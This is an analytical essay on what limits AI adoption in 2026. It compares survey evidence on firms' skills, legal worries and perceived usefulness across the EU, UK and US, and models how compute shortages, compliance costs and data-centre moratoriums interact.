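More data centres and lighter rules can only help organisations that are ready to use AI. Between December 2025 and May 2026, 17% to 20% of American firms used it, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Most of the others could have bought a subscription immediately, and few laws would have stopped them. If they lacked trained staff, usable data or a reason to use AI, TSMC's new fabs and the EU's postponement of duties would not make them start much sooner.

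### Why organisations may be the slowest part

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument depends on the difference between inventing a technology and learning to work with it. In his slides *AI as Normal Technology*, which share their title with the pair's essay, Narayanan illustrates four steps in this process. Language models are the new method, and an AI code editor is a product built on it. People who make simple apps for themselves are early adopters, and software tailored to each person would come last, once habits had adapted. A better model directly speeds up the first step, but the others also depend on designers, managers and customers.

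Electricity is often cited as a technology whose benefits depended on reorganising work. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor, left everything else where it was and gained little. The big gains came decades later, when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work. An insurer that gives its clerks a chatbot but keeps the same forms, approvals and job descriptions is so far like the factories that replaced only the engine. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe "a long causal chain" between more capable AI and its effects on society. They expect many of the limits on AI to lie outside the systems themselves, even if AI begins to improve itself.

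The political scientist Jeffrey Ding similarly argues from the history of great powers that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by training enough engineers to spread a new technology through the economy, and that inventing it first mattered less. In ChinaTalk's summary of his work, the United States trailed Germany in invention in the late nineteenth century but trained more chemical engineers to apply European discoveries. It later outcompeted Japan in computing by training more hardware and software engineers.

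Differences within Europe fit this account well. Eurostat's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026) reports that 42% of Danish firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2025, compared with about 5% of Romanian firms. The AI Act and the GDPR apply in both countries, and firms in both can buy the same models, so something other than EU law or the world supply of chips must explain the eightfold difference. Price may explain part of it, since a subscription costs more relative to wages in Romania.

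The historical parallel with electricity is weaker evidence. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by oliviahelens, objects that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first even if AI is not continuous with earlier technologies. Factory owners had to rebuild for electric motors, whereas an AI agent can often work with the software and written instructions a company already has. If agents can also do some of the reorganising, better models would speed up adoption, and compute would matter more than the electricity example suggests.

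Ding's cases are a weak guide to AI today for a different reason. They unfolded over decades, and nobody could stop American engineers from using German chemistry, whereas the American government can now refuse chips to Chinese companies. A shortage of engineers could determine which countries gain most by 2050 without being the main limit on AI in 2026. ChinaTalk also cites work by the political scientist Helen Milner and by the OECD showing that regulation and institutions influence how fast technology spreads, so slow organisations and bad rules are not entirely separate explanations.

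AI has also spread quickly for a technology that was expected to take decades. The law firm CMS, citing official figures, reports that the share of British firms with at least ten staff using AI rose from 12% in late 2023 to 35% in mid-2026. But the average number of AI technologies per user rose only from 1.4 to 1.6, and just 10% of these firms used AI extensively. Use is similarly limited among American firms. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 57% of users had AI in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Most had made no operational changes to support it, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. Firms have been quick to start using AI but slow to reorganise around it, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the later steps more than their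 view of early adoption.

If reorganising work is the main difficulty, young firms should be ahead of large old ones. *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) describes a study of euro-area firms in which venture-backed firms were among the most advanced users of AI, while family firms often used little or none. Yet *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity* (Colajanni, 2026) found that small and medium-sized firms were behind larger ones in every European country examined. Across the EU, 17% of firms with 10 to 49 staff used AI in 2025, compared with 55% of those with 250 or more.

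Part of that difference comes from counting a firm as a user if anyone in it uses AI. If every team had a 3% chance of using AI, a firm with six teams would have a 17% chance of counting as a user, and a firm with 26 teams would have a 55% chance. Large firms can therefore show higher adoption rates even if their individual teams are no quicker to adopt AI.

### What firms give as their reasons

Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, asks firms that have considered AI but don't use it why, and lets them give several reasons. *Why companies that considered AI decided against it*, by the AI Council at BCCI, an advisory body to Bulgaria's chamber of commerce, reports the 2025 answers. The most common reason was a lack of expertise (70%), followed by unclear legal consequences (54%) and worries about data protection (53%). Only 18% thought AI would not be useful.

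Those percentages cover only the 11.1% of firms that had considered AI but were not using it. Another 20% already used it. The remaining 69% had never considered it, so Eurostat has no reasons from them.

The share of firms that call AI useless depends heavily on which firms are counted. Markeviciute (2026), in *Why European businesses are not using AI tools*, reports that only 2.1% of medium-sized firms do so, and infers that European companies understand AI might be useful to them. But the figure is low mainly because most firms were never asked. 18% of the 11.1% of firms that were asked is 2.0% of all firms, so the same answers can look like a common objection or a very rare one. Markeviciute's numbers are more useful for comparing reasons. Medium-sized firms named cost about half as often as a lack of expertise, and a lack of suitable data about 60% as often.

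The US Census Bureau puts the question to a much wider group in its Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which goes to about 1.2 million firms. About 117,000 of them, or 10%, responded between November 2025 and February 2026, when the survey included extra questions on AI. It asked every firm with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not. These made up 56% of American firms, including those that had never considered it. *Data Show Limited AI Adoption Among North Carolina Businesses* (Smith) reports that in North Carolina, which closely tracks the country, 63% of these firms said AI did not apply to their business. The Bank of Canada (2026) also found, in a survey with 314 responses, that firms most often gave a lack of usefulness as their reason.

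It would be easy to conclude that Europeans want AI and lack the skills while Americans don't see the point, but the bases alone could produce that contrast. Suppose 63% of the European firms that never considered AI would also say that it did not apply to them. Adding the 18% of those that did consider it, the share of all European non-users who see no use for AI would be

$$\frac{0.69 \times 0.63 + 0.111 \times 0.18}{0.80} \approx 57\%$$

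which is close to the American figure.

The European Investment Bank (EIB) asks firms about obstacles to investment in general, so its results are weak evidence about AI in particular. In 2025 it interviewed 11,990 firms in the EU and 801 in the United States (Ipsos, *EIB Investment Survey 2025*, 2025). Of the EU firms, 79% cited a shortage of skilled staff as an obstacle and 83% cited uncertainty (EIB, *European firms show resilience, invest in green transition and match US companies*, 2025). The EIB (2025) also estimates that meeting regulatory requirements costs EU firms 1.1% of turnover, and up to 1.8% for small and medium-sized ones. This covers all regulation, and AI rules could account for only a small part of it while most of the AI Act's high-risk duties had yet to take effect.

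Law ranked higher in a European Commission opinion survey (Eurobarometer) published in October 2026, which covered AI and "algorithmic management" (software that helps managers assign work or judge staff). Cost, legal uncertainty and a lack of expertise ranked almost equally as barriers, according to The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026). Almost half of the firms said they did not trust such systems with decisions about staff. The AI Act classes managing workers as a high-risk use, which may be why law ranked so high.

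Companies that buy compute gave very different answers. In Futurum Group's *Chip Supply Is the Greatest Barrier to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), 26% of decision-makers named chips as their biggest constraint on adding data centre compute, and 23% named power and cooling. Futurum gives no sample size. The respondents had already decided they wanted more compute, so the survey was unlikely to include firms with no use for AI.

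| Who answered | Skills or knowledge | Law | Cost | No use for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU firms that had considered AI but did not use it, 2025 | 70% | 54% | About half as often as skills | 18% |
| North Carolina firms with no plans to use AI, winter 2025–26 | 22% lacked knowledge, 6% skilled workers | – | 7% | 63% |
| EU small and mid-sized firms, on AI and algorithmic management, 2026 | 48% | 49% | 50% | – |
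| Buyers of data centre compute, one answer each, late 2025 | 11% | 8% | 15% | – |

Dashes mark answers with no comparable figure.

### Why the answers can mislead

Firms meet obstacles to adopting AI in a certain order. A company that sees no use for AI never advertises for an AI engineer, and a company without an engineer may never ask its lawyers about the AI Act. In a hypothetical group of 100 firms, 60 have no use for AI, 50 lack the skills and 25 face a legal obstacle, with each problem independent of the others. Fifteen firms have none of these problems. If each of the others names only the first problem it meets, 60 will say they have no use for AI, 20 will cite skills and 5 will cite the law, although 25 face a legal obstacle.

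Removing the legal obstacle would then add five users. But if training and better products had already solved the other two problems, there would be 75 users, and removing the legal obstacle would add 25. The law would be as strict in both cases, but its shadow price would be five times as high in the second. Surveys of beginners are therefore a poor guide to what will limit the spread of AI once most firms have started using it.

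Medium-sized firms in Denmark were the most likely in the EU to cite a lack of expertise, at 15%, followed by those in Finland at 14%. These are two of the three countries where the largest shares of firms use AI. Presumably more firms there have tried to introduce it and found that they lack expertise, so a high share of firms reporting this problem can be a sign of progress.

The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that British firms most often cited a lack of need and limited skills as barriers to adopting AI, but firms that cited ethical concerns, high costs or unclear regulation rated those barriers as more significant. A hospital that can't lawfully share patient records may be unable to adopt a system that requires it to, while a shop that sees little use for a chatbot could soon change its mind.

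Few of these firms would name a shortage of chips, because they notice it only as higher prices or poorer service. They would instead report that AI was too expensive or not good enough. For light use, though, the price effect is small. If scarce compute raised the price of a $20 monthly subscription by half, the extra $120 a year would be about 0.2% of a $50,000 salary. Companies that run AI agents all day pay far more, and a shortage could well change their plans.

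Whether firms carry out their plans to use AI is better evidence than the reasons they give. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared firms' expected use with their actual use, according to TechInformed. In the third quarter of 2023, firms expected the share using AI to grow by more than 25% within six months, but it grew by 14%. In late 2025, over 20% of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026. The compute shortage that spring therefore doesn't seem to have stopped American firms from starting to use AI, though it could have limited how much they used.

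### How far Europe trails the United States

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the question and who answers it. The Federal Reserve (2026) cites a review of 16 surveys in which estimates of work-related use in the United States in mid-2024 ranged from 5% to 40%. Estimates still vary widely. The Census Bureau's figure for early 2026 is about 18% of firms, while a survey of senior executives put it at 78%, according to Britain's statistics office, the ONS. A fair comparison between countries requires asking the same question in each.

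| Measure | United States | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using generative AI, 2025 | 36% | 37% in the EU |
| AI-using firms with AI in more than two activities, 2025 | 81% | 55% in the EU |
| Firms using any AI, by executives' answers, winter 2025–26 | 78% | 71% in the UK |
| Workers using generative AI in their job, early 2026 | 43% | About 36% in the UK, less in France, Germany and Italy |

In the EIB's survey, which supplies the first two rows, European firms are no less likely than American firms to use generative AI, but they apply it much less widely. The American sample is small, but if about 290 of those firms used AI, sampling error would be around five percentage points either way, far less than the 26-point gap.

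European use has risen considerably since then. ACTMedia's *About 70% of Romanian companies made investments last year below EU average* (2026) reports an EU average of 67% for generative AI use in the EIB's 2026 survey, although a change in the question could explain part of the increase. In Germany, 37% of firms with at least ten staff used AI in 2026, as did 73% of those with 250 or more, according to Destatis' *Enterprises using artificial intelligence (AI) technologies, by employment size class* (2026).

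The mix of firm sizes explains little of any gap in the share of firms using AI. About 83% of the EU firms that Eurostat covers are small, 14% are medium-sized and 3% are large. Weighting each group's adoption rate by these shares gives Eurostat's average of 20%, and doubling the shares of medium-sized and large firms would raise it to only 23%. Firm size has more effect on the share of workers employed by firms that use AI, because each large firm employs many people. According to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, 18% of US firms use AI, rising to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

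Differences in industry mix could explain somewhat more. Over 60% of EU firms in information and communication use AI, and 40% in professional and scientific services, but generally fewer than 12% in construction, transport and hospitality, according to data.europa.eu's *Artificial intelligence in Europe*. If a tenth of all firms moved from the low-use industries to the high-use ones, average use would rise by about four percentage points. A difference of that size in industry mix between countries would explain a good part of the seven-point gap between American and British workers, but would leave much of the EU's gap in how widely firms apply AI unexplained.

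Income seems to matter too, since Denmark, Finland and Sweden lead the EU while Romania, Poland and Bulgaria come last. But it can't explain all the differences, because only 16% of firms in Italy use AI, which is below the EU average even though many EU countries are poorer. None of the figures in the table adjusts for income, industry and firm size together. Adjusting for all three would probably shrink the lag among workers considerably, but the difference in how widely firms apply AI looks too large to disappear.

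European law is a weak explanation for the remaining gap in AI use. Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the AI Act, yet its workers also trail Americans. A compute shortage is also a weak explanation, at least for light use. China is short of chips, but the China Internet Network Information Center counted 515 million users of generative AI there in June 2025, about 37% of the population. In the EU, 33% of people had used it in the three months before Eurostat's 2025 survey.

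### More code, but not many more releases

Programmers took up AI early and use it heavily, so their work can show what happens after adoption. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined the public activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub with records of their AI use. They compared developers who began using a tool with similar developers who had not. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes, or commits, by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

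AI has increased software development more than software use. Developers with AI started 50% more projects but published only 30% more releases, according to MIT Sloan's account of a study by Demirer and colleagues. The study also found a moderate increase in new apps across four large app stores, but no increase in total use. People still have to decide what to build, review the code and fix faults, and customers have to want the new apps.

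Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, so Demirer and colleagues regard the two as strong complements. A rough calculation shows what this implies. Let $C$ be the amount of coding and $H$ the human effort on everything else, both equal to one before AI. With that elasticity, and with weights chosen so that 2.8 times as much coding yields 30% more releases, output is

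$$F = \left(0.57\,C^{-3} + 0.43\,H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the amount of coding again would raise releases by less than 2%, while 10% more human effort would raise them by about 9%. Even with unlimited coding, the total gain in releases would be only about a third. In a team like this, more compute for coding agents would be worth very little until people can review and release software faster, or until agents can take over that work too.

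The 30% figure may understate the benefit. Each release now contains about twice as many commits, so some releases may include more improvements, and a count of releases does not measure quality. Many companies also update their software continuously without publishing releases on GitHub. The flat use of apps is harder to explain away, because faster review would not give customers more time to use them. However, that finding covers consumer apps, and a company that writes software for its own staff does not have to compete for users in an app store.

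## How compute limits and rules change each other's effect

How much a rule limits the use of AI can depend on the supply of compute. While chips are scarce, a rule that turns some customers away may not reduce total use, because other customers take the capacity. Once chips are plentiful, the same rule can reduce total use, because fewer customers are waiting for the capacity.

### A rule can bind in one region without binding worldwide

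Suppose customers in region A want 90 units of AI service and customers in region B want 50, but a rule in B blocks 20 of those, so permitted demand worldwide is 120 units. If data centres can supply only 100 units, and providers divide them in proportion to permitted demand, A gets 75 and B gets 25. Lifting the rule raises permitted demand to 140 units but adds no chips, so supply stays at 100.

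| World capacity | Use with the rule | Use without the rule | World use lost to the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 (A 75, B 25) | 100 (A 64, B 36) | 0 |
| 130 | 120 (A 90, B 30) | 130 (A 84, B 46) | 10 |
| 150 | 120 (A 90, B 30) | 140 (A 90, B 50) | 20 |

For a capacity of $C$, the loss is

$$\min(C,\ 140) - \min(C,\ 120)$$

which is zero up to 120 and reaches its maximum of 20 at 140.

At a capacity of 100, lifting the rule gives B about 11 more units, all of them taken from A. A firm in B can therefore be right that the rule holds it back, even though total world use is the same with or without the rule. Comparing the two regions would overstate B's loss. A uses 50 units more than B with the rule and about 29 more without it, so an analyst who assumed that the rule did not affect A would put B's loss at about 21 units instead of 11.

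Real providers don't share capacity so evenly. If A's customers hold long contracts, lifting the rule does little for B at first. If providers sell to the highest bidder, B's new customers get service only by outbidding someone else, so capacity moves to more valuable uses but total AI use doesn't grow. Chip production can shift between buyers in different countries in the same way. Nvidia, for example, moved factory capacity from chips for China to chips for American buyers.

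A regional rule can also restrict access worldwide if a company can't separate the customers it covers from the rest, as when American controls on foreign users led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for everyone. In the two-region example, B's rule blocks two fifths of local demand. If providers also withdrew two fifths of their service in A, total demand would fall to 84 units, leaving 16 units of capacity idle despite the shortage.

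The AI Act might have a mild effect of this kind. The Brussels Times' *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?* describes a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies, which found that nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures are headquartered outside the EU, most often in the United States. But companies that mention the Act haven't necessarily changed their products to comply with it, and some companies have responded to EU rules by redesigning only their European services.

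The price of compute can determine whether a rule helps the people it is meant to help. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2026) models a developer and two competing firms that pay to adapt the developer's AI model with their own data, as makers of legal assistants do. A rule that makes prices easier to compare forces the firms to compete harder on price, but thinner margins give them less reason to pay for adaptation, so quality may fall. In the model, consumers gain from such a rule only when compute or data preparation is expensive, presumably because the firms then do little adapting anyway and there is less quality to lose. Subsidies for compute, such as the 100 million yuan a year that Beijing's city government has promised, help consumers only when those costs are low. Qian and colleagues did not test these results on data. If they are right, a competition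 rule that helps consumers during a shortage could stop helping them when chips get cheaper.

### Comparing compliance costs with chip prices

A firm that spends $C$ a year on compute pays $rC$ more when the price rises by a fraction $r$. A fixed compliance cost $F$ is an equal burden when

$$F = rC, \quad \text{so} \quad C = \frac{F}{r}$$

A 2021 estimate put the cost of compliance for one high-risk system at €29,277 a year. The 30% rise in chip rents in early 2026 would add about the same amount to a yearly compute bill that was €98,000 before the rise.

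For a start-up that spends €10,000 a year on compute for a hiring tool, the price rise would add €3,000, and compliance would cost almost ten times that. A company with one high-risk product and a compute bill of €5 million would pay €1.5 million more for compute, about 51 times its compliance cost. Rules affect small firms more because compliance costs are largely fixed, while the cost of scarcity rises with the amount of compute a firm uses. If a start-up also had to set up a quality management system, its compute bill in the first year would have to be much higher, roughly €1.0 to €1.4 million, before the price rise cost it as much as compliance.

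Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, had a similarly uneven effect. *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation* (Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen, 2026) cites a study of 61 countries in which firms heavily exposed to EU markets lost an average of 8% of their profits and 2% of their sales after the law took effect. Small technology firms did worse, while large IT service companies showed no significant decline.

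The €98,000 is only a rough guide. The compliance estimate is five years old, describes a hypothetical product and leaves out legal advice. The high-risk duties also don't begin until December 2027, when chip rents could be much lower or higher than they are now. A provider whose product is not high-risk has none of these compliance costs, so only the price of compute matters for that firm.

The effect of scarcity on prices is also uncertain. The 30% rise understates it, because chips normally get cheaper. Epoch AI notes that AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, the price of a given amount of compute should have fallen by about 10% in the first five months of 2026. Rents were about 45% above that lower price, which reduces the break-even to €65,000.

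However, many firms buy tokens from a developer instead of renting chips, and the developer may absorb part of the increase. If it passes on only half, the break-even doubles to about €195,000. In the autumn of 2026, token prices fell while chip rents rose, so some customers may have felt no effect. There is no good measurement of how much of a rise in chip prices reaches customers.

Cost estimates for scarce compute and regulation leave out what firms give up. Scarcity also leads to usage limits and outages, which can be worse than a higher bill. According to Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds*, a third of European developers at small technology companies said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with rules, mostly because of data handling and safety checks, while 60% had made no such changes. Estimates of compliance costs don't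 include missing features, but customers may notice them more than a small price increase.

### Rules that investors only expect

A data centre has to earn back its cost over many years, so rules that may apply in 2030 can affect whether a company builds one in 2026. If those rules discourage building, less compute will be available later, even if the rules block nothing today.

Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen point out that delay can be rational when a company can't undo an investment and doesn't know what the rules will be. Suppose a site costs 100 to build. It will be worth 150 if no new rule arrives and 60 if one does, and the builder puts the chance of a rule at 30%. Building now brings an expected profit of

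$$0.7 \times 150 + 0.3 \times 60 - 100 = 23$$

If the builder waits a year and then builds only if there is no rule, the expected profit is $0.7 \times 50 = 35$, minus the cost of the delay. If delay costs a tenth of the profit, 31.5 remains, and waiting is better even though building now would be profitable.

A shortage changes this result because very high rents make a year's delay expensive. If the delay costs 40% of the profit, waiting brings only 21 and the builder should start at once. Scarcity therefore partly protects investment from uncertain rules, but only for sites that can open before the shortage ends. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) similarly reports that most American projects for 2027 are already progressing, while those for 2028 and later are more exposed to new rules.

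On 14 July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide pause on new data centres in the United States. For a year, the state will withhold permits from projects that could use 50 megawatts or more while it writes stricter standards. DC Byte's *What New York’s Data Center Moratorium Means for the Wider US Market* (2026) puts the state's pipeline of committed and early-stage projects at more than 2 gigawatts, slightly above OpenAI's entire capacity at the end of 2025. Developers can't avoid the pause by building in stages, because the order counts a project's full eventual size. It covers a planned campus at Niagara Falls, for example, even though the campus would start with 25 megawatts.

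A lobbyist told Long and Webb (2026), in *‘I wouldn't call it panic’*, that developers worried less about losing New York than about other states copying it. Lawmakers in 15 states had introduced similar bills. Some contractors were already more cautious. EC&M's *The Rising Challenge of Moratoriums on Data Center Construction and Industry Adaptation* quotes the head of a Minnesota electrical firm that had one project on hold because of local opposition. The firm now asks where a data centre will be and how likely it is to go ahead before spending much time on it.

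The cancellation figures are large but show little about causes. American developers halted an estimated $64 billion of planned investment in the third quarter of 2026 (McLaren, 2026, *Data center cancellations double*). EconoTimes counts at least $260 billion of cancellations accompanied by local opposition during 2026, but names no source. OpenAI plans to spend over $500 billion on nearly seven gigawatts of capacity for its Stargate project, or about $70 billion a gigawatt. At that price, the $64 billion would have bought about 0.9 gigawatts. The lost capacity would be larger if the $64 billion excludes chips, and much smaller if developers built elsewhere.

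There is also evidence that the expectation of rules speeds up investment. Brian Strawberry, chief economist at the construction consultancy FMI, told EC&M that speculators were rushing to sign projects before regulation arrived. Some of those contracts will bring construction forward, and others will probably never become buildings. Strawberry also expects moratoriums to determine where data centres are built without stopping them. In Construction Owners' *Maine data center moratorium debate offers key lessons for construction industry*, a lawyer makes the same prediction about a moratorium that Maine's governor vetoed. Both work with the building industry, but total spending supports their prediction so far. Commercial Observer's *New York’s Temporary Data Center Moratorium Could Mean Permanent Losses* reports that an investment bank had forecast $1.15 trillion of spending by the largest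 cloud companies over several years up to 2027, but later expected $1.1 trillion in 2027 alone.

Any effect on chip factories is harder to find, because the caution CNAS describes there has other causes. Fewer approved data centres could eventually mean fewer chip orders and then fewer factories, but TSMC raised its investment plan in the same month that New York announced its pause.

Rules on models and their uses could also make investors more cautious, but the evidence is mixed. Shen (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty* that uncertainty about AI rules exposes firms to political risk, so investors demand higher returns, which raises the cost of capital. But Gies Business (2025), the business school of the University of Illinois, describes a study in which shareholders welcomed American state and local laws against the misuse of AI, and the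 affected firms became less risky. Both findings could hold if investors dislike regulatory uncertainty more than regulation itself.

An IMF working paper, *Jurisdictional Capital and AI Regulation* (2026), examines share prices around the EU's proposal of the AI Act in April 2021. Firms with a deep presence in the EU and fast-growing AI staff earned higher returns than others, especially if they worked on high-risk AI. The study compares firms with one another, so it can't show that the proposal made AI companies as a whole more valuable. Investors may have expected experienced firms to gain because the Act would keep newcomers out.

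Europe's rules for crypto-assets may also have favoured established firms. *The impact of markets in crypto-assets regulation on venture capital funding* (Soares, 2026), a master's thesis, estimates that they raised quarterly venture funding for European crypto start-ups by 7% to 9%, but only late-stage companies clearly gained. Venture funding for European AI companies rose from just over $10 billion in 2024 to about $17.5 billion in 2025, according to Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe’s AI Race*. The AI Act clearly didn't stop investment, although funding might have grown faster without it. Expected rules also change what companies spend money on. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier research, finds that staff who work on AI ethics and safety use coming regulation to win larger budgets.

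### Whether securing compute should come first

In an opinion piece for CEPA, Elly Rostoum argues that governments pay too much attention to model outputs, liability and developers' safety promises. Rostoum thinks securing enough compute matters more, because demand for computing power has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, much faster than efficiency. Rostoum also compares large allocations of chips to agreements on military bases or nuclear cooperation. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) make the related argument that democracies have only a short time to pull ahead in AI infrastructure.

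CEPA's argument about what limits frontier developers is convincing, at least in 2026. Its case for supply over regulation is weaker, because two of the measures it recommends, faster energy permits and constantly updated export controls, are changes to rules. The choice is therefore partly between rules on chips and power and rules on models.

Governments can work on compute supply and regulation at the same time, because the officials who approve power lines are usually not the ones who write rules for chatbots, although parliaments have limited time for both. Power lines and factories take years to build, which could be a reason to put compute first, but rules are slow too. The EU, for example, waited a long time for its technical standards.

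CEPA says almost nothing about the harms that rules on models are meant to prevent. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists EU bans on certain kinds of predictive policing and emotion recognition, and British plans to criminalize the use of AI tools designed to produce sexual images of children. More compute would not prevent these harms and could make some of them easier to cause.

A shortage of compute is a reason to adopt such rules sooner. In the two-region example, suppose each unit of service is worth 1 to its user, but each of the 20 units that B's rule blocks also does 0.5 of harm to other people. With a capacity of 100 and no rule, users receive about 14 of those units, which do 7 of harm. The rule prevents that harm, and total use stays at 100 because other customers take the capacity. With a capacity of 140, the rule prevents 10 of harm but blocks service worth 20, so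 society would be better off without it. If each unit did 3 of harm, the rule would be worth having at either capacity. A government that makes compute plentiful should therefore reconsider its rules against minor harms, but has no such reason to drop those against serious ones.

It is also unclear how much compute a government needs to secure. In *Datacenter Delusions*, Leicht doubts that countries should by default aim for enough data centres of their own to run all the AI they use. The amount needed depends on how efficient future models become and how much compute goes into training, so a government could spend a great deal and still fall short.

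Failing to regulate models could make compute harder to obtain. Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed a nationwide pause on building data centres, told Long and Webb that slowing down would give people time to understand how AI affects the economy, privacy and children's mental health, and whether it threatens humanity's existence. Stricter rules on models might win over some people who oppose data centres for these reasons. But Strawberry thinks most local opposition is about electricity rates and strain on the grid, which rules on models would not address.
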